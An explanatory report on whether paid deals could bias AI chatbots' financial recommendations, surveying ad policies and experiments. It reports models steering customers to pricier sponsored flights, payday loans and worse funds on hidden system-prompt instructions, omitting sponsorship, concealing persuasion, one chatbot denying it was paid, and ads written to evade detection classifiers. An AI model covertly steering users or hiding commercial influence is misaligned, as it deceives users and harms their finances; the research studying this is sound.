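A bank can also be a large customer of an AI company, lend it money or own shares in it. None of these relationships gives the bank advertising space in the chatbot. The worry is that someone at the AI company adds a line to the system prompt, or adjusts the training, to please an important client. That would change the chatbot's answers without producing an ad that anyone could count.

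Favouring one big customer is also risky for a chatbot company. Intuit's $100 million is a tenth of the annual rate that ChatGPT's ads were earning by August, and other banks that buy AI models would be angry to learn that their supplier was sending savers to a competitor. A standard fee that every bank can pay wouldn't cause the same conflict, so it is the more likely way for payments to influence recommendations.

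### What the other companies promise

OpenAI's main competitors have quite different stated policies. The positions in the table come from *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, which collected them in May 2026. The dates for Google's ads come from *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

| Company | Ads | Relation to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In ChatGPT, on Free and Go | Below the answer, which OpenAI says they don't influence |
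| Google | In AI Overviews on desktop since May 2025, and in AI Mode | Separate from the answer |
| Microsoft | In Copilot | Below the answer, with a line of text linking the ad to the conversation |
| Anthropic | None in Claude | No influence from advertisers and no unsolicited product placements |

A company can have different advertising rules for different products. Google shows ads in its AI search results, but in January 2026 it said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). Someone who asks Google to recommend a savings account may therefore see an ad in one product but not in the other.

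Microsoft's format comes closest to mixing the ad with the answer. Copilot uses the whole conversation to choose an ad, then introduces it by explaining why it is relevant, which Microsoft calls an "ad voice". A sentence such as "Since you want to avoid fees, this account may suit you" would sound a lot like advice, even if it were labelled as an ad.

Anthropic makes the broadest promise, since it rules out product placements as well as ads. But this is the company's own description of its product, and nobody outside has verified it. Anthropic could still have other commercial ties without running ads, such as a partner's app or a bank that spends heavily on its models.

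The best-known statements from Meta, xAI and Perplexity are older, and all three companies may have changed their plans since. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. A chat about mortgages could then lead to mortgage ads on those sites without any change to the chatbot's answer. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from xAI's chatbot, Grok. Companies would then be paying for a place in the chatbot's recommendations, which the companies in the table all say they avoid. Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024.

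### Has a deal ever changed a financial recommendation?

These policies, announcements and ad counts show that financial companies pay for labelled ad slots and that a partner's card offers appear inside ChatGPT. They don't document any case in which a chatbot company's deal with a bank, card company or fund manager changed what the chatbot recommended.

Advertising also can't explain most of the brand favouring that researchers have measured. Zhi and colleagues found extreme concentration in March 2025, almost a year before ChatGPT had ads. In Backbase's audit, Chase and Bank of America led on Claude, which has no ads, as well as on ChatGPT, so OpenAI's ad business probably doesn't explain their lead.

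There could still be a deal that affects one chatbot, one product or one group of customers. Such a deal would be hard to detect from outside, especially if the contract were confidential, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exists. Researchers have shown that many models will favour a sponsor when instructed to in a system prompt, but the researchers wrote those instructions themselves.

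## What models do when told to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that one line in a system prompt can change a chatbot's recommendations. In the experiment, 23 language models acted as assistants on an imaginary flight-booking website that had sponsorship deals with a few airlines.

### Two flights to Mumbai

In each trial, a customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had two flights with similar schedules to choose from. One cost between $500 and $699, and the other, from a sponsoring airline, cost between $1,200 and $1,500. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but at the midpoints of those ranges it costs 2.25 times as much.

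The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines. It contained either a request to "prioritize displaying" their flights, a request to try to guide customers towards buying them, or a mention of company guidelines that recommended favouring them. With all three wordings, the model was free to recommend the cheaper flight, and the results did not differ significantly between them.

Wu and colleagues drew the sponsors at random for each trial from a list of 23 airlines, which separates the effect of sponsorship from the effect of a familiar name. If a model learned in training to favour Singapore Airlines, that preference raises the sponsored share when Singapore Airlines is the expensive sponsor and lowers it when the airline is the cheap rival. Over many trials the two effects roughly cancel out. They would not cancel out in a test with one fixed sponsor, where a model might often recommend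 a bank such as Chase without any instruction.

Choosing the sponsors at random doesn't separate the effect of sponsorship from that of price, though, because the sponsored flight was always the expensive one. Wu and colleagues also had no condition without a sponsor, so their figures don't show how often a model would have picked the expensive flight anyway. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiment on twelve models and nearly provides this comparison. The ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, chose the sponsored flight 47% of the time, but only 4% when the customer told them to disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines. For those models, at least, the sponsorship instruction probably explains most of the choices of the expensive flight.

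### Which models favoured the sponsor

Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and reasoning setting (whether the model reasoned in writing before answering). Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In a second experiment, the customer had already asked to book the cheaper flight. Wu and colleagues counted how often the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and, when it did, how often it failed to disclose the sponsorship. These are the results for four of the newer models, with ranges where the rate varied by customer and reasoning setting:

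| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up after the customer had chosen another | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% |

Claude recommended the sponsored flight least often, but when it mentioned that flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. It described the flight neutrally, making it sound better than the customer's choice in at most 4% of these replies, compared with 93 to 97% for Grok. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight from any model. Their prompts didn't tell the models to disclose the sponsorship or to hide it, so the last column shows what models leave out by default.

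The disclosure figures depend heavily on which model classifies the replies. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o. In *Just Ask for a Table*, GPT-4o labelled 33% of 1,000 replies as having undisclosed sponsorship, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b labelled only 5% of the same replies that way. Their counts of how often the models had recommended the sponsored flight also differed (47% and 65%), although this seems simple to count. Small differences between models in such tests therefore mean little, but a gap as large as the one between Claude and Grok is harder to dismiss.

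### Richer customers got the expensive flight

The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of richer customers and 49% of poorer ones. Wu and colleagues indicated wealth through jobs, such as neurosurgeon or warehouse worker. The gap was 57 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, though the paper gives that model's rate for poorer customers as 0%, 8% and 27% in different places. The 8% figure fits best because, with the 65% rate for richer customers, it gives both the 57-point gap and the 37% average across the two groups.

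The two groups had different reasons for travelling as well as different jobs. The richer customers were mostly going on holiday, to a concert or to see friends, while the poorer ones had urgent problems with family, work or housing. These different reasons may explain part of the gap.

A follow-up test gave the customer's wealth and the website's commission as numbers. Wu and colleagues then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

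log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the customer's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. A large β means the model responds strongly to the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and a large γ means it responds strongly to the website's commission. If the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the other costs $600, the extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of a customer with $5,000 but under 0.4% for one with $200,000. The website earns $13.50 at a 1% commission and $270 at 20%.

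Most models responded more consistently to wealth than to commission. In the repeat on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of customers with $500 and 93% of those with $200,000. With a 20% commission, the figures were 10% and 90%. If a bank's deal worked through a similar instruction, whether the bank was a sponsor might matter much more than how much it paid. An auditor who checked only whether banks that paid higher commissions were recommended more often could miss the steering.

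*Just Ask for a Table* presents its α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo as a close match for the original 0.86, but the two numbers seem to be on different scales. The 0.81 is in log-odds, which corresponds to a 69% chance of recommending the sponsored flight. The 0.86 must already be a probability, because the same column gives 0.00 for Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning, which never chose the sponsored flight. Log-odds of zero would mean it chose that flight half the time. The repeat therefore found the same tendency, but noticeably weaker.

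### Payday loans for people who can't pay the rent

Wu and colleagues' last experiment is closer to banking. The system prompt asked the model to promote Advance America and SpeedyCash, two payday lenders, "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". The customers included people who were a few hundred dollars short of the rent, unable to buy a brother's insulin, or broke after gambling away their savings.

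Nine of the ten models in this test promoted the lenders in at least 60% of replies, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100% with little or no reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in 0 to 1%. The instruction made it easy for every model to avoid promoting the lenders, since an expensive loan is rarely necessary for someone who has just gambled away their savings.

GPT-5.1 was among the nine, but in a parallel test it never promoted sponsored study services to people who wanted help with a maths problem. Perhaps this is because it had already solved the problem, so they didn't need the service, whereas someone short of money could still use a loan. A bank that sponsored a chatbot would be more like the lender, because its savings account would be relevant to anyone asking about savings accounts.

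*Just Ask for a Table* reports even higher rates for loans, 96% across the ten open-weight models and 100% of the 200 replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. But it counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning to avoid payday loans counted as promotion. The paper puts this error below 2% based on a check of 30 replies, which is too few. Even if none of the 30 contained an error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The reported loan rates are therefore best read as upper limits.

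### Newer models and investment advice

The original experiment used models from 2025 and earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. *Just Ask for a Table* tested two newer open-weight models, which were no more resistant. Qwen3.5-9B, from February 2026, recommended the sponsored flight in 81% of trials, and Qwen3.6-35B, from April, in 73%. Both are far smaller than the models behind the main commercial chatbots.

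In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ask a simulated customer one question about two products. A separate recommender, which didn't know who the sponsor was, then chose a product based on the customer's reply. When Li told GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from selling one of the products but that the model should remain helpful, none of the 40 recommendations changed. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's best feature and leave out the rival's, sponsored recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. The second instruction left 12 of the 40 customers worse off and none better off.

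A chatbot could do the same with savings accounts. Suppose the sponsor has a good app and its rival pays more interest. The chatbot asks, "Which matters more to you, a good app or a nearby branch?" The customer chooses the app, and the chatbot recommends the sponsor. The recommendation fits the customer's answer, but the chatbot never asked about the interest rate.

Li's result is mildly reassuring about GPT-6 Sol, but it doesn't show that the model would resist the flight instruction. GPT-6 Sol's only role in the sponsored part of the test was to write the question, and the 40 cases were all variations on one simple choice.

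*The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a setup that would suit investment products better. A model plays a financial adviser who earns commission, and a simulated investor decides each month whether to follow its recommendation or pay for a second opinion. Advice counts as deceptive only if the recommended product has the highest commission, the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. That isn't quite a dominated product, since a volatile investment can still do well by luck, but recommending it is hard to defend as a matter of taste. But the system prompt is much blunter than the one about flights, telling the model that it is self-interested and that its goal is to maximise commissions. The experiment therefore can't show how a model would respond to a gentle hint from a bank.

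### Asking for the cheapest

Customers can undo much of the steering in the flight test by asking for a neutral comparison table followed by the cheapest acceptable flight. With that request, the open-weight models chose the sponsored flight 1% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o never chose it.

*Just Ask for a Table* credits the table for the benefit, but the request also told the model to pick the cheapest option. When another version of the request asked for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table, the open-weight models chose the sponsor in 2.4% of trials. Most of the benefit probably came from giving the model a clear rule.

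A saver could ask for the account with the highest interest rate after any bonus ends and no monthly fee. This request would be less reliable than in the flight test, where the prompt already contained both options. In an ordinary chat, the chatbot also chooses which accounts to compare, and it may leave out the sponsor's strongest competitor.

### Is this just obedience?

The travel blog post View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the experiment only shows models following instructions, which is usually what people want from them, and isn't evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steers its users. The objection is right, and it is the main limit on what these tests can prove about banks, because Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsorship sentence themselves.

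The blog also suggests that richer travellers may be willing to pay extra for an airline such as Emirates. This objection is weaker because Emirates was no more likely than British Airways to be the sponsor.

The same sponsorship instruction led Grok to recommend the sponsor 83% of the time and Claude 28% of the time, so obedience doesn't explain all the results either. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, most models recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. A model's training therefore affects how much a sponsorship instruction changes its answers, and an operator can't assume that adding an instruction to protect the customer will cancel the effect.

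A company could get most of these models to favour a partner bank with one polite sentence of instruction, without retraining them, and could remove that sentence the next day.

### Do models promote their own makers?

Training can also make a model favour a company without any instruction in the system prompt. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI models for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with the models' benchmark scores. All three companies' models ranked their own makers' products higher than the scores justified, by 0.2 positions on average, and OpenAI's had the strongest tendency. The effect is small, equivalent to moving up one place in every fifth ranking, and the finding depends on whether the benchmarks capture what makes a model useful.

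Parikh found a much larger effect when he asked models to recommend an AI assistant. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But he didn't find the same for other products. Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

Google's models didn't favour Chrome, which suggests that training doesn't generally teach models to serve their makers' commercial interests. A simpler explanation for the Claude result is that developers teach a model its own name and describe it as a helpful assistant, so the name comes up when someone asks for an assistant. Neither study shows whether a developer would train a model to favour a partner's credit card, but Parikh's result suggests that a commercial relationship doesn't automatically create such a preference.

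### A reward for commissions

A developer could train a model to favour a bank without mentioning the bank, by rewarding the model for the money its answers bring in. Suppose Bank A pays $100 for each new account, and 3% of the people who see its name open one. Naming Bank A then earns $3 per answer on average. If Bank B pays $50 and 4% open an account, naming it earns $2.

If the model starts by naming each bank half the time, the average reward is $2.50. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely, so each round of training moves the model towards Bank A, even though more people wanted Bank B's account. Eventually the model would name Bank A almost every time. Someone who read the system prompt would find nothing about either bank. Rewarding clicks instead of commissions would remove the effect of the fee, but it could favour whichever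 bank's name people are most likely to click.

No chatbot company is known to train its model on commissions, but a similar commercial reward has been used in advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to write ads from data on how earlier ads had performed. The system's predictions of which of two ads would do better were right only about 57% of the time, a weak signal that was still considered good enough to train on. The model writes text for an advertiser but doesn't choose which advertiser to recommend.

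Training for sales can also make a model less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on the sales pitches that simulated shoppers preferred. With one training method, the share of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, despite an instruction to stay truthful. El and Zou report this as a 57% increase, but it means about 15 misleading pitches instead of 9 across 1,024 test products. Qwen's sales barely improved. Llama's sales improved more, and its misrepresentation rose less. The experiment does not show that the effect of sales training on honesty would be large.

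Training examples can shift a brand's position more directly. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) tested a model that judges how well ads match a search. Randomly removing half of one retailer's training examples made no real difference to its rank. Removing half of the examples that rated its ads as good or fair lowered its rank, though its own score hardly changed. The finding covers only one retailer in one specialised model, but it fits the idea that a brand gains more from favourable ratings than from appearing often.

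A chatbot could keep favouring a sponsor after the payments stop. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, describe how sponsored answers could end up in post-training data. Suppose a chatbot recommends a sponsoring bank, users rate the answer highly, and the developer adds it to the training data without noting that the bank paid. The next model may learn to recommend that bank without being instructed to. This is a warning rather than an experimental result, and a developer could prevent it by labelling sponsored answers before training.

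Operators can also change a model's word choices while it is writing. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) uses the term "probability placement" for undisclosed commercial influence on how likely a model is to name a company or rank it first. For example, adding 0.4 to the score for a bank's name multiplies its odds by about 1.5, which would raise a 20% chance of appearing to 27%. Nobody could see this in a single answer, but over millions of chats it would bring the bank a lot of customers.

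### Selling a place inside the answer

Advertising researchers have proposed several open ways to sell space within answers. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the earlier proposals into two groups.

In the first group, advertisers bid on words or short passages while the model is writing. In a simple version, the bids decide how much each advertiser can change the probability of the next word. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of naming Bank A, and Bank A's bid buys it a fifth of the influence over that word. The chance rises to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100%, or 28%. The payment changes the recommendation itself. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* notes that readers can't easily discount its effect because they don't see what the answer would have been without it.

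In the second group, advertisers bid on a whole question or answer. This can work with ads written in advance, but a bank would have to value each question separately and might see what the customer had asked.

Xu and colleagues propose a third method. The chatbot writes its answer without ads, and the system then inserts labelled, prewritten ads between the sentences. Banks bid on broad subjects such as savings accounts, and the system weights each bid by how well its subject fits each possible position in the answer. ChatGPT's ad auction similarly weights bids by relevance. Each winner pays the value that the other advertisers lose because its ad is shown. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 possible positions, a laptop ran the auction in about 1.25 seconds.

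This method leaves the chatbot's own sentences unchanged, so it comes closer than word-by-word bidding to the separation that OpenAI promises for its ads. The recommendation above an inserted ad could still be biased, for example by a reward used in training.

*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) tries to keep out ads that would make the answer worse overall. An ad can compete only if the advertiser's bid, multiplied by the ad's relevance, exceeds a threshold based on the relevance of the ordinary content. But a bank that makes a large profit from an expensive loan can afford a high bid, so its ad could pass even if a cheaper loan would be better for the customer.

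## Whether readers or software can recognise a paid recommendation

Wu and colleagues showed that many models will promote a sponsor when a company tells them to, but their tests used imaginary customers. Experiments with real people show that such a chatbot can change their choices and that few of them notice.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better than the others on average, and about 20% of people would have chosen one by chance.

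| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

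The last column shows the average share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias was counted as zero. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting. People who suspected bias on the search page did little better than chance at identifying the sponsored books.

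Talking to a chatbot did little by itself to change which books people chose. Their choices changed when the chatbot was told to persuade them, and the five models were about equally persuasive. Telling the models to hide the persuasion made them less effective, but people still chose sponsored books twice as often as expected by chance, and only 14.6% noticed any bias.

### Faint praise for the other books

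The chatbots rarely lied. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and linked the books to the reader's tastes. They described the other books flatly or added warnings about them. Unenthusiastic treatment of the other books predicted that a reader would choose a sponsored one better than praise for the sponsored books did. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation.

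A chatbot could do the same with savings accounts. It could write a friendly paragraph about the sponsor's account and mention a better one only with a caveat that applies to every account, such as "may not suit everyone".

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for $1. People the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. But more than 60% of people in every group took the dollar, so few were very attached to their choice. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of the people who had kept it.

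The experiment doesn't show that anyone ended up with a worse product, because a reader persuaded to choose one popular novel over another may enjoy it just as much. To measure harm, researchers need to test choices where one option is objectively better than the others.

### Two funds, two fees

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) sets up such a choice with two funds that track the same imaginary share index. One fund is always a dominated product, meaning that it leaves the investor with less money than the other whatever the market does. Which fund is dominated depends on the amount invested.

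Each fund charges a fixed fee for every purchase and takes a percentage of the final value. If an investor spends *x* on a purchase, pays a fixed fee *β* and later loses a share *α* of the value, the investor ends up with

(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*)*g*

where *g* is the growth of the index. Both funds track the same index, so *g* is the same for both and can't change which one is better.

Suppose Fund A charges 1 per purchase and takes 2% at the end, while Fund B charges 2 per purchase and takes 1%. Before any growth, the investor has:

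| Purchase | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 × 0.98 = 48.02 | 48 × 0.99 = 47.52 |
| 100 | 99 × 0.98 = 97.02 | 98 × 0.99 = 97.02 |
| 200 | 199 × 0.98 = 195.02 | 198 × 0.99 = 196.02 |

Fund A is better for the small purchase because the fixed fee matters more there. Fund B is better for the large one because the percentage matters more. If the index doubles, the first row becomes 96.04 and 95.04, and A is still ahead. In general, the break-even purchase is

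[*β*ᴮ(1 − *α*ᴮ) − *β*ᴬ(1 − *α*ᴬ)] / (*α*ᴬ − *α*ᴮ)

which here is (1.98 − 0.98)/0.01, or 100.

One fund in the experiment charged 2 units per purchase plus 9% of the amount invested, and the other charged 6 units plus 3%, so the fees were equal at an investment of about 66.7 units. Investors chose how much to invest each period, between 15 and 100 units, before they saw these fees. The advice could therefore affect only their choice of fund.

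### A chatbot that promotes the wrong fund

For the main experiment, Greubel and colleagues recruited 2,100 investors online in April and May 2026. Some chose a fund without help. Others first had to talk to a GPT-5 mini chatbot, which had access to the fees and the amount they were investing. Its instructions, which the investors couldn't see, were to steer undecided people subtly towards one of the two funds, picked at random, and never to mention its commitment to that fund.

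When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better for 1,000 different amounts, it was correct 99% of the time, so any bad advice in the experiment came almost entirely from the instructions. The instructions also told the chatbot to keep to three short sentences and to avoid calculations unless someone asked for a simple one, which made its advice harder to check.

This table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund. It includes a smaller extra test with 200 investors and 200 people who said they worked as financial advisers.

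| Source of advice | When it promoted the better fund | When it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person earning a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser earning a commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot with no stated owner raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The same chatbot could therefore greatly help or seriously harm investors, depending on an instruction they never saw.

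The chatbot misled many people who seemed to know what they were doing. Among those investing more than the break-even amount, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted the wrong fund. Greubel and colleagues conclude that financial literacy may not be enough to protect people. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because only 28.1% of those investing less than the break-even amount chose correctly without advice. Without advice, most people in both groups picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which was the right choice only for the larger investors. Many of them may have been following a rule of thumb instead of calculating the total cost, and it is easier to talk someone out of a rule of thumb than a calculation.

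Investors in the experiment also had little money at stake. Choosing the wrong fund cost them less than 9 pence on average, at the experiment's exchange rate of 400 units to the pound, and few people would check a chatbot's arithmetic to save that much. Someone choosing a pension fund has far more reason to be careful, but real fees are harder to compare, and nobody tells the customer afterwards which fund was better.

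Investors seemed barely to notice that anything was wrong. On a five-point satisfaction scale, they gave the chatbot with no stated owner an average of 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could prompt a review of a chatbot's advice, but with a gap that small, a company would need many ratings to see a problem and would learn almost nothing from a single customer's rating.

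### Knowing that the bank has an interest

In the bank version, another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the chatbot was promoting. Investors knew about this bonus. Greubel and colleagues expected that knowledge to make them more sceptical, but it had no measurable effect.

The researchers described the result as a warning against relying on disclosure, but they tested a weak kind. Investors didn't know how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it, so the disclosure gave them no reason to distrust one fund more than the other. The experiment also introduced the bank and the conflict of interest together, so people may have trusted the chatbot more because it came from a bank and less because of the conflict. Finally, the results are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the disclosure could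 plausibly have led up to about 9 more investors in 100 to choose correctly.

### Chatbots against human advisers

In Greubel and colleagues' study, the human advisers also earned £2.50 for a successful recommendation, and investors knew the advisers stood to gain. The bank's chatbot still succeeded more often than the advisers who were ordinary people, by 9.9 percentage points when both promoted the better fund and by 13.6 points when both promoted the worse one.

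Professional advisers came much closer to matching the chatbots. When the adviser promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still chose correctly, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined. Each professional group had only about 100 investors, so that gap could easily be due to chance. A bank that replaced biased professional advisers with a biased chatbot might therefore not mislead a larger share of its customers, but the chatbot could talk to far more of them.

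Greubel and colleagues examined the chats to try to explain the chatbots' advantage over humans. The chatbots sent longer replies, but investors exchanged about as many messages with them as with people. GPT-5 mini then rated how persuasive each conversation was, giving the chatbots an average of 6.22 out of 9 and the humans 4.73. After adjusting for this score, the chatbots' advantage fell from 12.2 points to 2.2. GPT-5 mini was partly rating its own writing, which might have inflated the scores, but another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced similar results.

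The chatbots' arguments were ordinary. In 91% of conversations they mentioned fees, which an honest adviser would also discuss. To promote the wrong fund, a chatbot only had to stress whichever fee was lower for that fund.

### Half the readers missed the label

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, also tested whether people recognise ads within a chatbot's answers. They had 179 Americans use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. For some participants, the chatbot included brand names in its answers, with or without a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

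Across the groups that received ads, 67 to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant felt that the chatbot "was just giving suggestions", and another compared it to a search engine, which also highlights popular products. These guesses were sensible because chatbots also name famous brands without being paid to.

*Ads That Talk Back*, the published version of the study by Tang, Sun and colleagues, reports that only 30 of the 58 participants who could have seen the label (51.7%) noticed it, and only two clicked on it. More people tried to deal with the ads by talking to the chatbot, for instance by asking it to remove a mention of Nike.

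Asking the chatbot whether it is advertising isn't a reliable test either. One participant asked and received a denial that it was paid. Greubel and colleagues also instructed their chatbot never to disclose its commitment to one fund. A truthful answer depends on whether the model has information about the payment and whether the company allows it to disclose this, and the customer can't check either.

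Tang and colleagues tested two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Participants responded more favourably to products that GPT-4o promoted without a label than to those that GPT-3.5 promoted, so the study's results may understate how smoothly current models can promote products.

### What a useful label would say

Better-designed labels can make a difference. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Everyone used the same chatbot, but the notices they saw before and during the chat varied.

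People's support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when they saw no notice, and by 13.1 points when they saw a prominent notice that the content came from AI. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

The plain AI notice probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the group without the notice, at least 98% knew. Since August 2026 the EU has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, but a bank could comply fully without telling customers that its chatbot favours one fund.

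Warnings don't always reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), some of the 2,610 participants saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). They trusted it slightly less, but the warning had only a limited effect on whether its advice swayed them.

Salvi and colleagues' "Sponsored" labels also had little apparent effect. The share of sponsored choices was 61.2% without labels and 55.5% with them. That difference could be chance, but a real reduction of up to about 12 points would also fit the data. The groups with and without labels took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart, which weakens the comparison.

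The type of information people received may explain these differences. Salvi and colleagues' readers knew which books had sponsors, and Greubel and colleagues' investors knew that the bank had an interest, but neither group saw the instructions behind the advice. A next test could repeat the fund experiment with a notice such as "This chatbot has instructions to steer you towards Fund A". The political result suggests that this would work better than a general disclosure, but the result may not hold for financial choices, and people may start to ignore a notice they see every day. The notice would also have to be truthful, and companies that want to hide their steering are the least likely to provide a truthful one.

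A label can also change where readers prefer an ad. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, collected 18,576 judgments on answers that were almost identical except for the position of an ad. Readers liked ads labelled "Sponsored" best at the end of the answer. They preferred unlabelled ads inside the answer, towards the end, where they interrupted less. An operator that tested unlabelled ads and kept the version people liked would therefore tend to place them inside the answer. These readers knew that every answer contained an ad, so the study doesn't show how many would have spotted one unprompted.

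### Teaching software to find ads

Software could check every answer a person receives, much as an ad blocker checks web pages. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, in this case answers with and without an ad. It learns from examples that someone has already sorted.

Those examples are hard to get because there seems to be no public collection of real ads that chatbot companies have inserted into answers, so researchers make their own. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained their classifiers on a collection that began with 30,731 answers from Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and two other services. Its creators took products from real search ads and had language models write them into 13,996 of the answers. Deol, Contro and Brandao (2025)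 had a model generate all 630 of their training conversations.

This method gives the classifier the exact location of each ad, but it treats every original answer as free of advertising. If one of the four services had already been favouring a partner in those answers, the classifier would have learned to treat that as normal.

Heineking and colleagues compared three main approaches to detecting ads. The simplest classifies a sentence using only its words, either by checking which words appear or by averaging numbers that represent their meanings. The second takes two neighbouring sentences and estimates whether the second would follow the first in an ad-free answer. A sudden mention of one airline in a general list of travel tips might fail this test. The third processes the whole answer and labels each word or word fragment as part of a product name, an advertiser's name, other advertising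 text or ordinary text.

Most of the classifiers did very well on *precision* (the share of their alarms that are correct) and *recall* (the share of ads that they find) when tested on ads like those in the training set.

### When the ads become subtler

Heineking and colleagues then acted like advertisers trying to avoid detection. They had newer models write ads for the same products in four styles, which could be obvious or subtle, and emotional or factual. Subtle ads with factual arguments were the hardest to find for nearly every classifier:

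| Classifier | Precision, original ads | Recall, original ads | Recall, subtle factual ads from newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, marking words | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, marking words | 98.7% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 96.4% | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 97.6% | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 99.2% | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Support vector machine, averaged words | 47.0% | 81.2% | 50.8% |
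| Random forest, words present | 88.3% | 91.4% | 43.0% |

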